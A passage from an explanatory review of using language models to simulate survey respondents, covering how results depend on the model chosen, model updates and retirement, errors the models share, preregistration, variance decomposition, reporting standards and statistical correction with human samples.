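Ku and colleagues measure spread with what they call a variance ratio, the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the real answers. A ratio of 1 would mean the predictions vary as much as people's answers do.

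Of the three models, only gpt-oss gave more varied answers without refusal training, and it also lost the most accuracy. Gemma 3's answers became much narrower. This suggests that refusal training is not a main cause of narrow answers, because all three models should then have given more varied answers without it. A researcher who had tested only one of these models could have concluded either that refusal training narrows answers or that it keeps them varied, depending on which model they chose.

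The differences are large enough to matter in practice. Always guessing the most common answer to each question would have given 46.6% accuracy. All three original models did better, but only Qwen3.5 still did without refusal training.

The effect was also inconsistent on a single sensitive question, which asked respondents to place themselves on a scale from 0 (independence for Taiwan) to 10 (unification with China). Without refusal training, gpt-oss's accuracy on this question fell from 28.2% to 18.6%, while Gemma 3's rose from 12.0% to 18.5%. The original Gemma 3 may have been avoiding clear positions on the question, but that wouldn't explain why gpt-oss became less accurate.

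The variants kept their instruction tuning and other preference training, so they don't show what a base model would have done. The modification may also have damaged abilities unrelated to refusals, which could explain some of the lost accuracy.

### New versions and withdrawn models

The model can also change without the researcher choosing to change it. Many studies use models hosted on the developer's computers, and one model name can cover several versions. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which had three dated versions and a default that could change with each release. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) found that the same prompt gave significantly different simulated survey answers over a three-month period.

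Results can change abruptly when a model is updated. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) followed OpenAI's models for 18 months on a materials science task where the right answers are known. An update in November 2024 changed the size of a model's typical error by nearly half a unit in one day. In a silicon sample, a change like that could look like a shift in public opinion.

Newer versions of a model don't seem to simulate people better. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared successive releases in ten product lines, using the same Lithuanian survey. The newest release scored lower than an earlier one by more than the margin of error in five lines, and higher by that much in none. The 11 models released after the first round of tests had a median score of 0.641, against 0.701 for the 36 older ones, but this difference could be due to chance.

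Part of the apparent decline may also come from the scoring. GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest score of all 47 models, 0.510, while the older GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.743. About 0.16 of that gap comes from one component, which tests whether engagement at work links employees' attitudes to their performance. This component varies a lot between samples of 100 people. The new models also ran with the least reasoning their settings allowed.

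Still, there is no sign of the steady improvement one would expect as models become more capable. Hu and colleagues did find that more capable models were better at stating the share of a population that would give each answer. But the Lithuanian study had models answer as individuals, and progress on one task does not guarantee progress on the other.

Developers also withdraw old models, and nobody can then exactly repeat the studies that used them. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that a provider shut down four of the paper's eight models only a month after they were measured. It also cites the case of Johnson and Obradovich, who could not rerun the prompts from their published study after OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003. Santurkar and colleagues' best-known evidence of a liberal lean came from the same model, so that result can't be rerun either.

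There seem to be no figures on model retirement for silicon samples, but biomedical research gives an idea of the scale. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) matched the 50 models that researchers used most with their retirement dates. In 42% of the cases where a paper used one of these models, the developer had retired it before publication or was due to do so within two years. The median time from publication to retirement was 538 days. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) points out that a successor's outputs may not be comparable, so switching to it may change the results.

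An open model avoids both problems, since a researcher who keeps a copy can run the same version years later. But this limits the choice of models, because developers usually offer the strongest ones only as hosted services.

### Errors that the tested models share

A result that stays the same across models can still be wrong. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tastes without distinction*, simulated 9,249 Americans who had said in 2012 which of 17 kinds of music they liked. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 each answered as every one of these people 15 or 30 times, producing 554,940 simulated respondents. All three models overstated the popularity of the same ten genres, often by a wide margin.

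| People who like the genre (%) | Survey | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic rock | 51 | 96 | 95 | 99 |
| Country | 44 | 77 | 74 | 77 |
| Gospel | 26 | 86 | 89 | 76 |
| Bluegrass | 19 | 71 | 64 | 60 |
| Jazz | 28 | 65 | 57 | 32 |
| Reggae | 16 | 7 | 14 | 11 |

A specification curve for classic rock with these three models would be almost flat, at nearly twice the true value. Averaging the models would not help with gospel, since the average would be 84% and the true value is 26%. Agreement between models is evidence about the truth only to the extent that their errors are independent, and these three models' errors clearly are not.

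The models also misrepresented which tastes go together. Ma and colleagues measured the strength of association between every pair of genres and found almost no relationship between the human and simulated values (a correlation of 0.06). For example, the association between liking blues and liking classic rock was 0.40 among people but 0.04 in the simulated data. The average strength over all pairs was close to the human figure (0.247 against 0.264), so comparing only the averages would have missed the problem. These results pool the three models, and pooling can itself create associations between genres that one model overrates more than the others do. But the weakened associations also appeared when the models were analyzed separately.

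The silicon samples turned differences between social groups into stereotypes. In the survey, women were about 11 percentage points more likely than men to enjoy Broadway musicals, after adjustment for age, income and other characteristics. The silicon samples made that gap about 45 points larger. Women were also about 5 points more likely to enjoy country music, but that gap nearly disappeared in the simulation. Bisbee and colleagues had found a similar problem in political surveys. Their simulated averages all fell within one standard deviation of the real ones, a generous margin, but regressions of the simulated answers on demographic characteristics often led to different conclusions than the same regressions on people's answers.

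Shared training text is a likely cause of such matching errors, since models from many developers also named the same tree in Parikh's One-Word Census. But Ma and colleagues gave all three models the same prompt, which asked about all 17 genres at once. If that format makes models more likely to say yes, it would bias all three in the same way. A test with several prompts could separate the two explanations.

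Another common error, seen in the Lithuanian survey, was that simulated employees answered too consistently. Those who were positive about one aspect of work tended to be positive about everything. The average correlation between two questions was 0.22 among the 263 real employees and 0.25 among the 100 whose profiles the models received. It was higher than 0.25 for 42 of the 47 models, with a median of 0.36. A researcher who used simulated employees to test a questionnaire would therefore overestimate how well its questions measure a single attitude.

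Kumagae and Kaneko found that models can share a failure but reach it in opposite ways. They measured the distance from each real respondent to the nearest simulated one and took the 95th percentile, which describes the people the simulation represents worst. They then divided this by the 95th percentile of the distances from real respondents to the nearest other real person. A second sample of real people scores 1.00. The six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on the American part of the World Values Survey, and between 1.28 and 1.37 on the ANES.

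They then measured the reverse, how far each simulated respondent was from the nearest real one. Gemma 4 12B, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B scored below 1 on both surveys, so their simulated people stayed close to typical respondents and missed the unusual ones. On the ANES, GPT-5.4-nano, Qwen3.5 9B and gpt-oss-20b scored between 1.14 and 1.21, so they produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real respondent. A more varied sample might help the first group but would probably make the second group worse.

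Simulating more people narrowed the gap only slowly. Kumagae and Kaneko increased the number of simulated respondents per demographic group from 100 to 10,000 for three of the models, and the scores on the World Values Survey fell to between 1.09 and 1.13. If the trend continued, these models would need at least 500,000 simulated respondents to represent a group as well as 100 real people do.

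## Testing whether a finding depends on the model

To find out whether a finding depends on the model, a researcher repeats the study with other models and changes nothing else. The researcher has to choose the models and the rules for judging them before seeing the results, since choosing afterwards could be another way to pick a favourable answer. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many adults in a city support a charge for driving into the centre. The test has eight steps.

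### The procedure in order

1. State the application and the quantity wanted. The share of adults who support the charge, the gap between drivers and non-drivers, and the effect of an argument against it are different quantities, and a model may get only one of them right. Cummins recommends also naming the human data for comparison and the measure of success. The researcher should decide how large a difference matters too. If the question is whether a majority supports the charge, 58% and 70% lead to the same conclusion, but 48% and 52% do not.

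2. Fix the candidate models, prompts, settings and exclusion rules. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, offers a template that asks for exact model versions, full prompts, and a rule for refused or malformed answers. The researcher can drop them, retry them, fill them in or count them as a separate category, and each choice can change the result.

3. Run a small task-completion test. The researcher counts refusals, answers outside the permitted options, and commentary, without looking at the level of support. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), also recommend checking for implausible combinations of answers. Twenty usable answers in a row are weak evidence, since a model that fails 14% of the time would still manage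 this in one test out of 20. With 100 usable answers in a row, the corresponding failure rate is 3%.

4. Include the base and post-trained versions of the same model where the developer has released both. Two unrelated models also differ in size and training text, so a gap between them does not show what post-training did.

5. Repeat the calls with nothing changed. With 500 simulated respondents and support near 50%, chance alone gives the result a standard error of up to 2.2 points. Repeating the calls over several weeks can also reveal updates by the developer. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), researchers put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024, partly to track such changes. A model that always gives the same answer passes this test perfectly, so stable results need not be accurate.

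6. Run every configuration on the list. If the list is too long, a random sample of it will do, as long as the researcher fixes the size of the sample first.

7. Compare the results with human answers, using the distance between two human samples as a baseline. The comparison should cover groups as well as the total. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center report, found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

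8. Report all the results, including failed configurations, with exact model versions and dates. Vaccaro points out that testing three models named in advance and reporting all three is much stronger evidence than testing six and reporting the three that worked.

### Whether preregistration is worthwhile

Preregistration means publishing a study's plan before collecting data. The economist John Horton and colleagues saw little benefit in preregistering an experiment that takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. Vaccaro replies that researchers should preregister such experiments because they are so quick and cheap that nothing else limits how many versions a researcher can try.

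Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency for a number someone has just seen to pull their next estimate towards it. The effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive across 2,430 configurations, which varied the model family, system prompt, question, treatment of outliers and other factors. A researcher could pick three models from different developers that all showed human-like anchoring and present them as a robustness check. Readers would find this convincing, although most other configurations would not support it.

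Preregistration can't stop a dishonest researcher from running everything first and then registering whatever worked. Vaccaro's template therefore includes a question about how many prompts and which models the researcher tried during piloting, but this relies on an honest answer. Publishing the code doesn't solve the problem either, because others can repeat the final configuration without seeing the ones the researcher abandoned. Preregistration is most useful to honest researchers, who might otherwise reject a model because its answers look wrong.

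Researchers can leave room for changes in the plan if they state the rule for making them. For example, they might commit to switching to a second prompt if more than 10% of the pilot answers are unusable. The plan can't guarantee that the list of configurations is good. Desai and colleagues note that comparing several prompts identifies only the best of a limited set that reflects the researcher's own intuitions.

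### Dividing the variation with eta squared

If three models estimate support for the charge under two prompts, for example, the researcher can calculate how much of the variation in the estimates comes from the choice of model and how much from the choice of prompt.

| | Prompt 1 (%) | Prompt 2 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 66 | 68 |
| Model B | 52 | 48 | 50 |
| Model C | 58 | 54 | 56 |
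| Average | 60 | 56 | 58 |

The total variation is the sum of the squared differences between the six results and their average of 58. The differences are 12, 8, −6, −10, 0 and −4, so the total is 144 + 64 + 36 + 100 + 0 + 16 = 360.

The models' averages differ from the overall average of 58 by 10, −8 and −2. The squares of these differences add up to 168, and each model has two results, so the model accounts for 2 × 168 = 336 units. The prompts' averages differ from 58 by 2 and −2. The squares of these differences add up to 8, and each prompt has three results, so the prompt accounts for 3 × 8 = 24 units.

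Eta squared (η²) is the variation that a choice accounts for, divided by the total:

η² for the model = 336 / 360 = 93%
η² for the prompt = 24 / 360 = 7%

The two shares add up to 100% because Prompt 1 gives a result 4 points higher with every model. Swapping Model B's two results would leave the model's share at 93% but reduce the prompt's to below 1%. The remaining 6% would be an interaction, meaning that the prompt's effect depends on the model. With only one run per configuration, an interaction looks the same as random variation, which is another reason to repeat the calls.

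In this example, the choice of model matters far more than the choice of prompt, so a researcher who had tested several prompts on one model would have missed most of the uncertainty. However, eta squared measures disagreement, not error, because its calculation doesn't use the true level of support. It would be 93% whether 50% of adults support the charge, which would make Model B right on average, or 30% do, which would make all three models badly wrong.

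Eta squared also describes only the models and prompts tested. Without Model A, the total variation would be 52 units, 36 from the model and 16 from the prompt, so the model's share would fall to 69%. Adding a third prompt with very different wording could also reduce the model's share. Because eta squared is a share, it doesn't show whether the differences are large enough to matter. If every difference from the average were a tenth as large, the results would range only from 57% to 59.2%, but the model would still account for 93% of the variation. Researchers should therefore also report the range in percentage points.

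### Prompt Specification Curve Analysis

Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, combine eta squared with a specification curve in a method they call Prompt Specification Curve Analysis. The researcher lists the defensible options for the model, the persona, the framing of the question, the style of the system prompt, the temperature, and the number of worked examples in the prompt. Crainic, Yee and Koh applied the method to three questions from the 2024 ANES. Their full grid had 2,592 cells across six models, and they used 600 specifications in the analysis.

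The main source of variation depended on the question. On gun control, the framing accounted for 16.0% of the variation and the model for 6.5%. On the other two questions, the model accounted for more than any other choice. So a researcher can't assume that the model always matters most, or use the result for one question to decide what to vary for another.

In the gun control figures, the six choices taken separately account for less than half of the total variation, assuming a roughly balanced grid, because no choice except framing had a larger share than the model. The rest must come from interactions between choices or random variation. Changing one choice at a time from a single starting point would miss the interactions.

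The direction of the gap between Democrats and Republicans was much more stable. It was consistent in 95% of specifications on two questions and 83% on the third, far above a threshold of about 49% that Crainic and colleagues obtained by shuffling the data. But on the questions they considered well posed, the simulated gap was between 1.71 and 2.17 times as large as the real one. A researcher could rely on such a result to learn which party is more in favour of a policy, but not by how much, and checking whether the specifications agree would not reveal the error.

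### Comparing base and post-trained models fairly

Base and post-trained models need different prompts to work well, so comparing them with each using its own prompt mixes the effect of training with the effect of the prompt. Running both versions of a model with both prompt formats separates the two effects. Suppose the total variation distances between the models' answers and people's answers are as follows.

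| | Plain transcript | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Base version | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Post-trained version | 0.40 | 0.37 |

To learn what post-training did, the researcher compares the versions within a column, where the format is the same. Post-training increased the distance by 0.15 with the transcript but by only 0.03 with the chat format, so both figures belong in the report. To decide which version to use, the researcher compares each in its better format, which gives 0.25 for the base model and 0.37 for the post-trained one. In Shapira and colleagues' games, using the same format for both kinds of model roughly halved the base models' ratio of wins to losses.

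Researchers should also try the same number of prompts on both versions. If the distance varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of ten prompts will beat a random one by about 0.05 on average. A researcher who tries ten prompts on the base model and one on the post-trained model could mistake that advantage for an effect of training. To make the test fair, researchers should also choose the best prompt for each version on one set of human answers and compare the chosen prompts on another set.

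Using the same method to read every model's answers can also be unfair. Post-trained models did much worse on SimBench when Hu and colleagues read their answer letters instead of asking for percentages. But if a study needs individual answers, asking for percentages tests the wrong task, however well the model does it.

Unusable answers need to be handled separately because base models usually produce more of them. Suppose 20 of a base model's 100 replies are unusable and 60% of the rest support the charge. Then 48 replies support it, and total support could be between 48% and 68%, depending on what the unusable replies would have been. If a post-trained model has 2 unusable replies out of 100 and the same 60% among the rest, the range is only 59% to 61%. Comparing only the usable answers would hide this difference.

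### Averaging and voting across models

Running many configurations and comparing them with people takes work, and it is tempting to average several models instead. The benefit of doing so follows from an identity:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the models − average squared distance of the models from their own average.

In the example, the models' averages were 68, 50 and 56. Their mean is 58, and their average squared distance from it is 168 / 3 = 56. If true support is 55%, the models' squared errors are 169, 25 and 1, which average 65. Subtracting 56 leaves 9, the square of the mean's 3-point error. If true support is 40%, the squared errors average 380, and subtracting 56 leaves 324, the square of an 18-point error.

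Averaging therefore removes only the part of the error on which the models differ. By this measure, it can't do worse than the models do on average, so it is sensible when nothing is known about which model is best. It can still do worse than a single good model, as with Model C when true support is 55%. It also fails where the models share a large bias, as they did when Ma and colleagues asked about gospel music.

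Averaging across models can also create a false impression of a divided public. If one model always answers "support" and another always answers "oppose", their average is an even split. That split may happen to match people's answers, but it comes from the number of models on each side. Adding another model that always answers "support" would raise average support to 67%.

Majority agreement has a similar weakness. Suppose three models predict whether an argument will raise support, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one model. If each model is right only 40% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 35% of the time, which is worse than one model.

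Taking a majority vote for each simulated respondent also makes the answers less varied, because it reduces the share of minority opinions even when every model represents them correctly. Suppose 60% of people who match a persona support the charge, and each model reproduces this share exactly. The majority of three independent answers is "support" 65% of the time, and with eleven answers this rises to 75%.

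### Choosing by pilot or benchmark

Another shortcut is to collect a few human answers, pick the model that comes closest, and use it for the rest of the study. With a small pilot sample, this often selects the wrong model. Suppose true support is 50%, one model gives 53% and another gives 44%. The second model looks better whenever the pilot result falls below 48.5%. This happens by chance about 38% of the time with 100 people and about 17% of the time with 1,000.

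Choosing a configuration on half of the human data failed in Cummins's study of just-world beliefs, which had only 85 people, but worked better with the 500 election survey respondents. In the election data, the configuration that did best on the first half had a correlation of 0.877 with the human pattern of associations in that half and 0.804 in the second half. Cummins thinks the method probably worked better because the sample was larger, but the two studies also measured different things.

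Such selection also happens outside universities. Verasight, a polling company, tried five OpenAI models when it simulated 1,500 respondents' approval of Donald Trump, and found that GPT-4o-mini performed best. Verasight disclosed this, so readers can take it into account. A model chosen for its accuracy on a set of answers tends to look more accurate on those answers than it really is, so a fair estimate needs answers from people whose responses weren't used to choose the model.

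Even a large pilot helps only with the quantity it measures. Li and Ji found that the prompt that produced the most realistic answers in a control group usually made estimates of treatment effects worse. Likewise, a pilot that measures support for the driving charge can't show which model best predicts the gap between drivers and non-drivers.

A general benchmark requires no human answers from the population, but it measures something less similar to the task. It has some value for estimation, since Hu and colleagues found that models with more general knowledge were much better at stating how a population would answer. There is less reason to trust it for simulating individuals, since Cummins saw no advantage for newer models in either study. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Verasight tried to improve simulated answers with step-by-step reasoning, voter records, information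 about attitudes and a better model. These additions did not reliably improve accuracy, and the predictions of Trump's job approval got worse. Verasight has a commercial interest in the comparison, but its finding agrees with Cummins's.

Rothschild and colleagues warn against assuming that a model's performance carries over from one use to another, or from the past to the future. Benchmarks and earlier studies can help a researcher shortlist models, but the final choice should depend on a test with the population and quantity being studied.

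### Reporting standards

In June 2026, AAPOR's members amended its ethics code, *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), to cover simulated respondents. The code states that AI-generated responses are not research participants and that researchers should not call such data a poll or survey. Researchers must identify the generated cases, explain how they produced them, report the number of human responses, and state at which steps they validated the AI's output. But the code does not explicitly require them to name the model version that generated the responses.

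The task force report that preceded the amendment puts these details in a second, voluntary tier of "enhanced" disclosures, which include the model's name and version, dates of use, settings, prompts and the reason for choosing the model. Rothschild and colleagues urge journals to require these disclosures. Their sample statement for a study with 500 synthetic responses meets the minimum standard, but it gives only a date and the name of a commercial product, not the model. Readers couldn't tell from such statements whether two studies had used the same model.

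In *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues present GUIDE-LLM, a more detailed checklist that they developed over two rounds of expert voting. To pass, an item needed support from more than two thirds of the 80 experts in the second round. The 14 items that passed include the exact model version, date of access, number of runs, prompts and any human validation. A comparison with other models did not pass and is optional. Researchers can therefore report all 14 items without showing whether their finding depends on the model.

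Some proposals from individual research groups go further. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025), on political and social science, recommends that researchers summarize the other models, prompts and settings they explored. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) provides a preregistration template and a reporting checklist, and encourages independent teams to repeat a study with different model families and later versions.

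| Standard or proposal | Exact model version | Results from other models |
|---|---|---|
| AAPOR's code | Not explicitly required for generated responses | Not required |
| Rothschild and colleagues | Recommended | Recommended as a check, but not a disclosure item |
| GUIDE-LLM | Core item | Optional item |
| *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* | Recommended | Summary of those explored |
| Vaccaro's template | Included | All results, if the study tests generalisation across models |

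ESOMAR (2025), an international association for the research industry, announced a revised code for market research with the International Chamber of Commerce in June 2025. According to Daily Research News, the code sets out responsibilities for synthetic data and personas and emphasizes transparency and human oversight. A client who buys a silicon sample may still need to ask which model produced it and whether the vendor tried others first.

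## Correcting simulated answers with human answers

Running several models shows how much their answers differ, but it doesn't correct an error they all share. A sample of human answers to the same question can be used to correct that error. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) call this use of human answers statistical calibration in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, and contrast it with the more common heuristic validation.

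In heuristic validation, a researcher shows that a model's answers resemble people's in some cases and then trusts the model in related cases where nobody has asked people. The evidence might be that its answers correlate highly with published effects, or that readers can't tell them from human ones. Improving the prompts or fine-tuning the model also counts as heuristic validation if the researcher then uses the model's answers as they are. In calibration, the researcher asks some real people the question, measures the gap between their answers and the simulated ones, and adjusts the estimate by that gap.

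Hullman and colleagues accept heuristic validation for exploratory work, where simulated answers help a researcher decide which hypotheses or designs to test on people. For confirmatory work, which tests a hypothesis stated in advance, they recommend calibration because it rests on explicit assumptions and gives a valid margin of error.

Simulated answers can mislead even exploratory research. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. At those rates, screening ideas by significance would not raise the share that are right. If 10 of 100 ideas are right, about 8 of those 10 would pass the simulated test, but so would about 75 of the 90 wrong ones, so only about 10% of the ideas that passed would be right.

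### When simulated answers can replace human ones

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, work out when a researcher could do without human answers altogether. One requirement is "no training leakage": the model must not look accurate merely because it has already seen the test material. When they gave GPT-4o the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions of bills from the US Congress, it completed 344 word for word, which suggests it had already seen them.

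The other requirement limits the model's errors. For a single analysis, it is met if replacing human answers with simulated ones doesn't change the averages that analysis uses. A model is safe in every analysis only if its answers match the human measurement everywhere.

Even small errors in a model's answers can bias a study's results if they are correlated with what the researcher wants to study. In the example of the charge for driving into a city centre, suppose a model overstates support by 5 points among drivers and understates it by 5 points among non-drivers. If the city has equal numbers of each, the estimate of overall support is exactly right, but the estimated gap between the groups is wrong by 10 points. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet the 95% confidence intervals from a regression on those labels contained the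 true value only about 40% of the time.

A researcher can deal with leakage, for instance by using an open model and a question written after its release. Checking the model's errors is harder because it requires human answers to the same question.

### The correction

Write Y for a person's answer (1 for support, 0 otherwise) and S for the model's answer when it simulates that person. Averaged over the whole population,

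mean of Y = mean of S + mean of (Y − S).

This holds for any model, however bad. The researcher can estimate the first term on the right from thousands of simulated answers, which cost little. The second term needs people, but a modest random sample will do, as long as the model also simulates each person in it. The estimate is therefore

corrected share = simulated share for everyone + (human share − simulated share for the same people).

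Suppose 200 randomly chosen adults answer the question about the charge and 52% support it. Two models then simulate those 200 people and 10,000 other residents.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated share, 10,000 residents (%) | 70 | 45 |
| Simulated share, the 200 people (%) | 70.5 | 44.5 |
| Human share, the 200 people (%) | 52 | 52 |
| Gap, human minus simulated (points) | −18.5 | 7.5 |
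| Corrected share (%) | 51.5 | 52.5 |

The models disagreed by 25 points before the correction and by one point after it. Each model's bias appears in the simulated share for everyone and, with the opposite sign, in the gap, so it cancels out. After the correction, the choice of model affects only the precision of the estimate.

Ludwig and colleagues tested this on the bills, which trained people had already labelled by policy topic. They had several GPT models label samples of 5,000 bills under many prompts, and used the human labels for only 250 of them in the correction. Most combinations of model and prompt gave substantially biased regression results before the correction. Correcting them brought the results close to unbiased for every combination, and the 95% confidence intervals then contained the true value about as often as they should.

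They add that the correction guards against picking a model for its results, since the corrected estimates are all of the same quantity. This protection is only partial, because corrected estimates still differ by chance, as the 51.5% and 52.5% do. A researcher who tried twenty models could still report the most convenient estimate.

The correction also passes on any chance error in the human sample. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a South Korean survey in which 1,466 people rated claims about COVID-19 on a four-point scale. Across all respondents, the average rating of the false claims was 2.04. Four ways of prompting gave averages from 1.77 to 2.06, and a correction based on 74 people moved all four to 2.11 or 2.12. This improved the worst estimate but made the other three less accurate. Without the full survey, researchers could not have known which three were better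 uncorrected.

### How much precision the model adds

Rearranging the formula shows where a gain in precision can come from:

corrected share = human share + (simulated share for everyone − simulated share for the same people).

The term in brackets is the model's estimate of how much support among the 200 people differs from support in the city as a whole. Model A predicts slightly more support among the 200, so the correction lowers the human figure by half a point. This helps only if the model's predictions distinguish people who are more likely to support the charge from those who are less likely to.

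A weak model's adjustment is mostly noise, so the researcher should multiply the bracket by a weight λ. With unlimited simulated answers, the simulated share for everyone has no sampling error, and the variance of the estimate from n people is

[Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, S) + λ² Var(S)] / n.

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ = Cov(Y, S) / Var(S). Putting this back into the formula leaves Var(Y)(1 − ρ²)/n, where ρ is the correlation between people's answers and the simulated answers for the same people. A purely human sample of m people has a variance of Var(Y)/m, so the corrected estimate is as precise as one from

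n / (1 − ρ²)

people. This number is the effective sample size. The table gives it for 200 people, with the margin of error when 52% are in favour. The last column uses the full adjustment (λ = 1) and assumes that simulated answers vary as much as people's do.

| Correlation ρ | Effective sample, best weight | Margin of error (points) | Effective sample, full adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | ±6.9 | 100 |
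| 0.2 | 208 | ±6.8 | 125 |
| 0.4 | 238 | ±6.3 | 167 |
| 0.5 | 267 | ±6.0 | 200 |
| 0.7 | 392 | ±4.9 | 333 |

If a model's answers are uncorrelated with people's, the best weight for them is zero, so they do no harm. The full adjustment makes the estimate less precise than one from the 200 people alone whenever the correlation is below 0.5. With the best weight, a correlation of 0.4 improves precision slightly, and no configuration in Cummins's study of just-world beliefs had a correlation above 0.4 with people's real scores.

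This method also works better with a model's estimated probabilities than with a realistic silicon sample. Suppose a model outputs the true probability of support for each profile, and these probabilities correlate at 0.4 with people's answers. Drawing a yes or no from each probability, as a realistic simulation should, adds noise that lowers the correlation to 0.16 and the effective sample from 238 to 205. A model that estimates shares for each profile well may therefore be more useful here than one that emulates people well.

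### What the correction assumes

The 200 people have to be a random sample of the population, or the researcher has to know how to weight them. Suppose Model A overstates support by 30 points among drivers and 6 points among non-drivers, which averages 18 points in a city with equal numbers of each. If four fifths of the people who reply are non-drivers, the measured gap is only about 11 points and the corrected share is 59% instead of 52%. Weighting the replies by driving status would fix this problem, but the researcher can't weight by a characteristic that wasn't recorded.

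The simulated residents must come from the same population as the 200 people and get the same question. If their profiles came from the whole country, the bracket would reflect how the country differs from the city, as well as chance. The model also has to stay the same throughout. If the developer updates it after it has simulated the 200 people, the gap will have been measured on a different model from the one that produced the other answers.

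The researcher must also settle on a model without using the human answers that will correct it. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) states this as a requirement that predictions be external to the outcomes being corrected. Choi and colleagues trained a model on the same 74 people whose answers they used for the correction. The model had largely memorised those answers, so the measured gap between its answers and theirs was close to zero. The correction therefore moved the model's average only from 1.57 to 1.58, still far from 2.04. Choosing a prompt or model by its fit to the 200 people causes a milder form of the same problem.

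The remedy is to use different people's answers for training the model and for correcting it. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) divided 1,000 human answers from a diet survey between the two. The error was lowest when they used 200 for training and 800 for correction.

A correction for one question doesn't carry over to another, because the gap between simulated and human answers depends on the question. GPT-4.1 overstated the share of Americans who like gospel music by 60 points but understated the share who like reggae by 9. Applying the gospel correction to its 7% for reggae would give −53%. The correlation between simulated and human answers also varies by question. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) suggests that a model might be good at predicting who would pay $4 more for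 an oat-milk latte but bad at predicting who wants to ban gas stoves. A company should then ask more people the second question, but it can't measure how much the model's accuracy differs between the two until it has some human answers.

Correcting the overall estimate also doesn't correct the estimate for each group. In Krsteski and colleagues' diet survey, one overall correction reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. A researcher who wants to measure the gap between drivers and non-drivers needs enough human answers from both groups. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) concludes that no minimum sample size works in every case, because the number needed depends on the response rate, the subgroup and how much answers vary, among other things.

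The correction also leaves the individual simulated answers as biased as before. It adjusts one average, and other quantities need their own versions of the formula, so it does not produce a corrected dataset that researchers can use for every analysis.

### Measured gains from mixed samples

Studies that combine human and simulated respondents have so far gained little precision. In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) proposed treating human answers as the gold standard and model predictions as extra, possibly informative observations. According to Hullman and colleagues, adding 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, a gain of 13%. When estimating an average, a gain of that size corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between predicted and human decisions.

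Krsteski and colleagues tested four ways of simulating answers to three survey questions, using answers from 100 people for the correction. Without the correction, the estimates missed the true averages by 35% to 86%. With the best weight, the error fell to between 3% and 5%. The effective sample size grew by an average of 1% to 7%, with a maximum of 14%, equivalent to 14 extra people. With the full adjustment, it shrank by 32% to 43%, as the formula predicts for weak correlations. The best weights averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, so the corrected estimates relied mostly on the 100 people's answers.

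Better models may increase these gains, but Hullman and colleagues doubt they can increase them much. People often answer the same question differently on another day, which limits how well any model can predict their answers.

In an experiment, each arm needs its own human answers, because the model's bias may differ between arms. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) presents software that corrects each arm separately and can give each its own weight. The software also calculates how to divide a budget between human and simulated answers. In the paper's example, the budget is $5,000, a human answer costs $5 and a simulated one costs one cent. The best plan uses 970 people and 7,500 additional simulated people, and is as precise as a study of about 1,900 people. Spent only on human answers, the same budget would pay for 1,000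 people. But the example uses artificial data, in which the correlations between human and simulated answers are about 0.6 to 0.8, well above what the studies of real people suggest.

Larger gains are possible when a model can read material that ordinary statistical methods can't use. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2026) reanalysed an experiment that made randomly chosen scientific papers free to read and counted their citations. GPT-4o-mini read the abstracts and judged which of two papers would get more citations, among other comparisons. In one setting, using these judgments as background variables improved precision as much as adding nearly 50% more papers would have. Asking the model to predict each case's outcome directly worked badly. In a second dataset, about people arrested on drug charges,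 it predicted that none of them would reoffend, so its predictions were all the same and couldn't improve precision.

Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough human answers to estimate the bias would do just as well with those answers alone. For a short online survey, the answer is often yes. A correlation of 0.4 adds the equivalent of 38 people to a sample of 200. At $5 per answer, surveying 38 more people would cost $190, a saving that may not justify the work of simulating thousands of residents. The method is more useful when each human answer is expensive.
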